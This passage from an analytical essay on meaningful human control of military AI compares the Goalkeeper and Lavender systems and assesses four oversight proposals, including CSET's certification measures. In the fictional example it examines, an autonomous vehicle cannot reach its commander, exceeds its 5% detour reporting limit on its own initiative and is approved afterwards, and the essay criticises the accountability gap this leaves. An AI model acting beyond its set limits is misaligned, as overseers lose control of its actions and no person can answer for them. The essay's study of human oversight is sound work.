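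| Time | About 20 seconds, by the army's choice | Ample before the mode is on, seconds afterwards |
| Understanding of the situation | Poor: the officer checked only whether the person was a man | Good while few other objects are nearby |
| Ability to predict the system | Poor: the officer did not examine the intelligence behind a name | Good: it fires at a narrow class of fast missiles |

Goalkeeper scores better than Lavender's reviewers, even though it fires without human consent and they had to approve every strike. This result would change if the ship entered a busy strait, where the crew could no longer foresee what the gun might encounter, or if the reviewers had twenty minutes, the raw intelligence and superiors who accepted refusals. The IDF disputes the officers' account, and the process in its written procedures would score much better.

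Hepworth and colleagues give a similar list, drawn from two earlier reviews, that adds extensive testing and an accountability framework covering the system's whole life. These additions are useful because an operator cannot supply them. For example, a crew may understand their screen perfectly and still not know that the developer never tested the system near airliners.

A critic at the Modern War Institute doubts that meaningful human control is a separate standard. One common version requires enough information about the attack, a positive human action to start it, and accountability for the result. The critic argues that the information requirement adds nothing, because the law of armed conflict already obliges attackers to gather that information. This may be right legally, but engineers and trainers still need to know what display, how much time and what practice a person needs to meet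 the obligation. The positive action requirement is also ambiguous, because a crew that switches on an automatic mode has acted, though perhaps hours before the shot.

### Four proposals

Amoroso and colleagues want to extend meaningful human control from autonomous weapons to decision support. In their view, people should be able to check what the AI reports having perceived, form a considered view of its advice and filter that advice. They propose interfaces that slow down high-stakes decisions, a clear division of responsibility from design to use, and training in scepticism. They would prefer a binding treaty, with national manuals as the fallback.

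Their example of nuclear early warning shows why they distrust speed. A missile may take less than 30 minutes to arrive, and faster detection should give leaders longer to think. But a rare false alarm could start a nuclear war, so someone has to check the AI's warning. If, hypothetically, the system saved four minutes and the extra check took six, leaders would have two minutes less than before.

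The main difficulty with the proposal is that armed forces would have to give up some of the speed for which they bought the software. They would lose little when commanders created the hurry, since most houses and headquarters will still be there in an hour. When the enemy sets the pace, an interface that slows people down could get people killed. The proposal's authors are also not optimistic about a treaty.

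Hepworth and colleagues propose meaningful human command instead. They think requiring constant supervision defeats the purpose of autonomy. They base their proposal on mission command, in which a leader explains the purpose and limits of a task and lets subordinates work out how to do it. A machine would receive the commander's intent in a form it could process, then act within tested limits.

They illustrate this with a fictional ground vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to report any detour that adds more than 5% to the journey and to include a recommendation. A fallen tree forces a 7% detour. The vehicle sends its message, but the radio link is dead, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves it afterwards.

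Because the soldier survives, the example hides the problem of accountability. Had he died on the detour, the commander could have said that he never authorised it, and the developer could have said that the vehicle followed the commander's broader intent. A human driver who used initiative in this way would answer for it personally, but a vehicle cannot. The paper places accountability with the whole military unit, which may leave no particular person to answer. It also concedes that mutual trust, a principle of mission command, does not apply to machines. The vehicle in the example is unarmed, and a 7% excess would be much harder to forgive in the area a drone may bomb.

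Two scholars at the US National Defense University propose Synthesized Command and Control, which would build human choices, including the commander's intent, into software from the start. They argue in Breaking Defense that final approval comes too late, because algorithms have by then positioned forces and ranked targets. Their model treats a system's behaviour as a spectrum, *A*(*f*). Slow components represent lasting matters such as policy and intent, and fast components represent reactions to local events. A weighting function, *W*(*f*), strengthens or weakens each component to produce the system's actual behaviour, *S*(*f*).

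An earlier version of *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) also called for mandatory human checkpoints when a situation escalates and for decision logs that others can audit. The checkpoints would help with situations the weights did not account for, and the logs would show who set the weights.

The criticism of late approval is persuasive, since a ranking can remove most of a commander's options before anyone sees them. The weighting function is less convincing because some legal rules are not a matter of degree. A system that gives "do not attack civilians" a very high weight may still attack them if enough other considerations favour the attack. Programmers could make such rules absolute, but the software would still have to recognise a civilian. An error in the weights would also affect every decision at once. Neither version reports a test.

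CSET proposes more modest measures for decision support. Commanders should set the time, place and context in which staff may use a system. Operators involved in lethal decisions should pass an examination, and units should renew their certification regularly. Each unit should have a responsible-AI officer, similar to a safety officer, who reports incidents and records software flaws and user mistakes.

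An armed force could adopt these measures without a treaty or new technology, and they would produce records that an investigator could use. Their weakness is that the force would be supervising itself. A certified reviewer can still have only 20 seconds to assess each target, and a responsible-AI officer who depends on the commander for promotion may hesitate to report that the pace is too fast.

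Incident records are also limited because they contain only the mistakes that somebody noticed. CSET's measures would be stronger if people outside the unit also re-examined a random sample of strikes, including those nobody had reported as mistakes.
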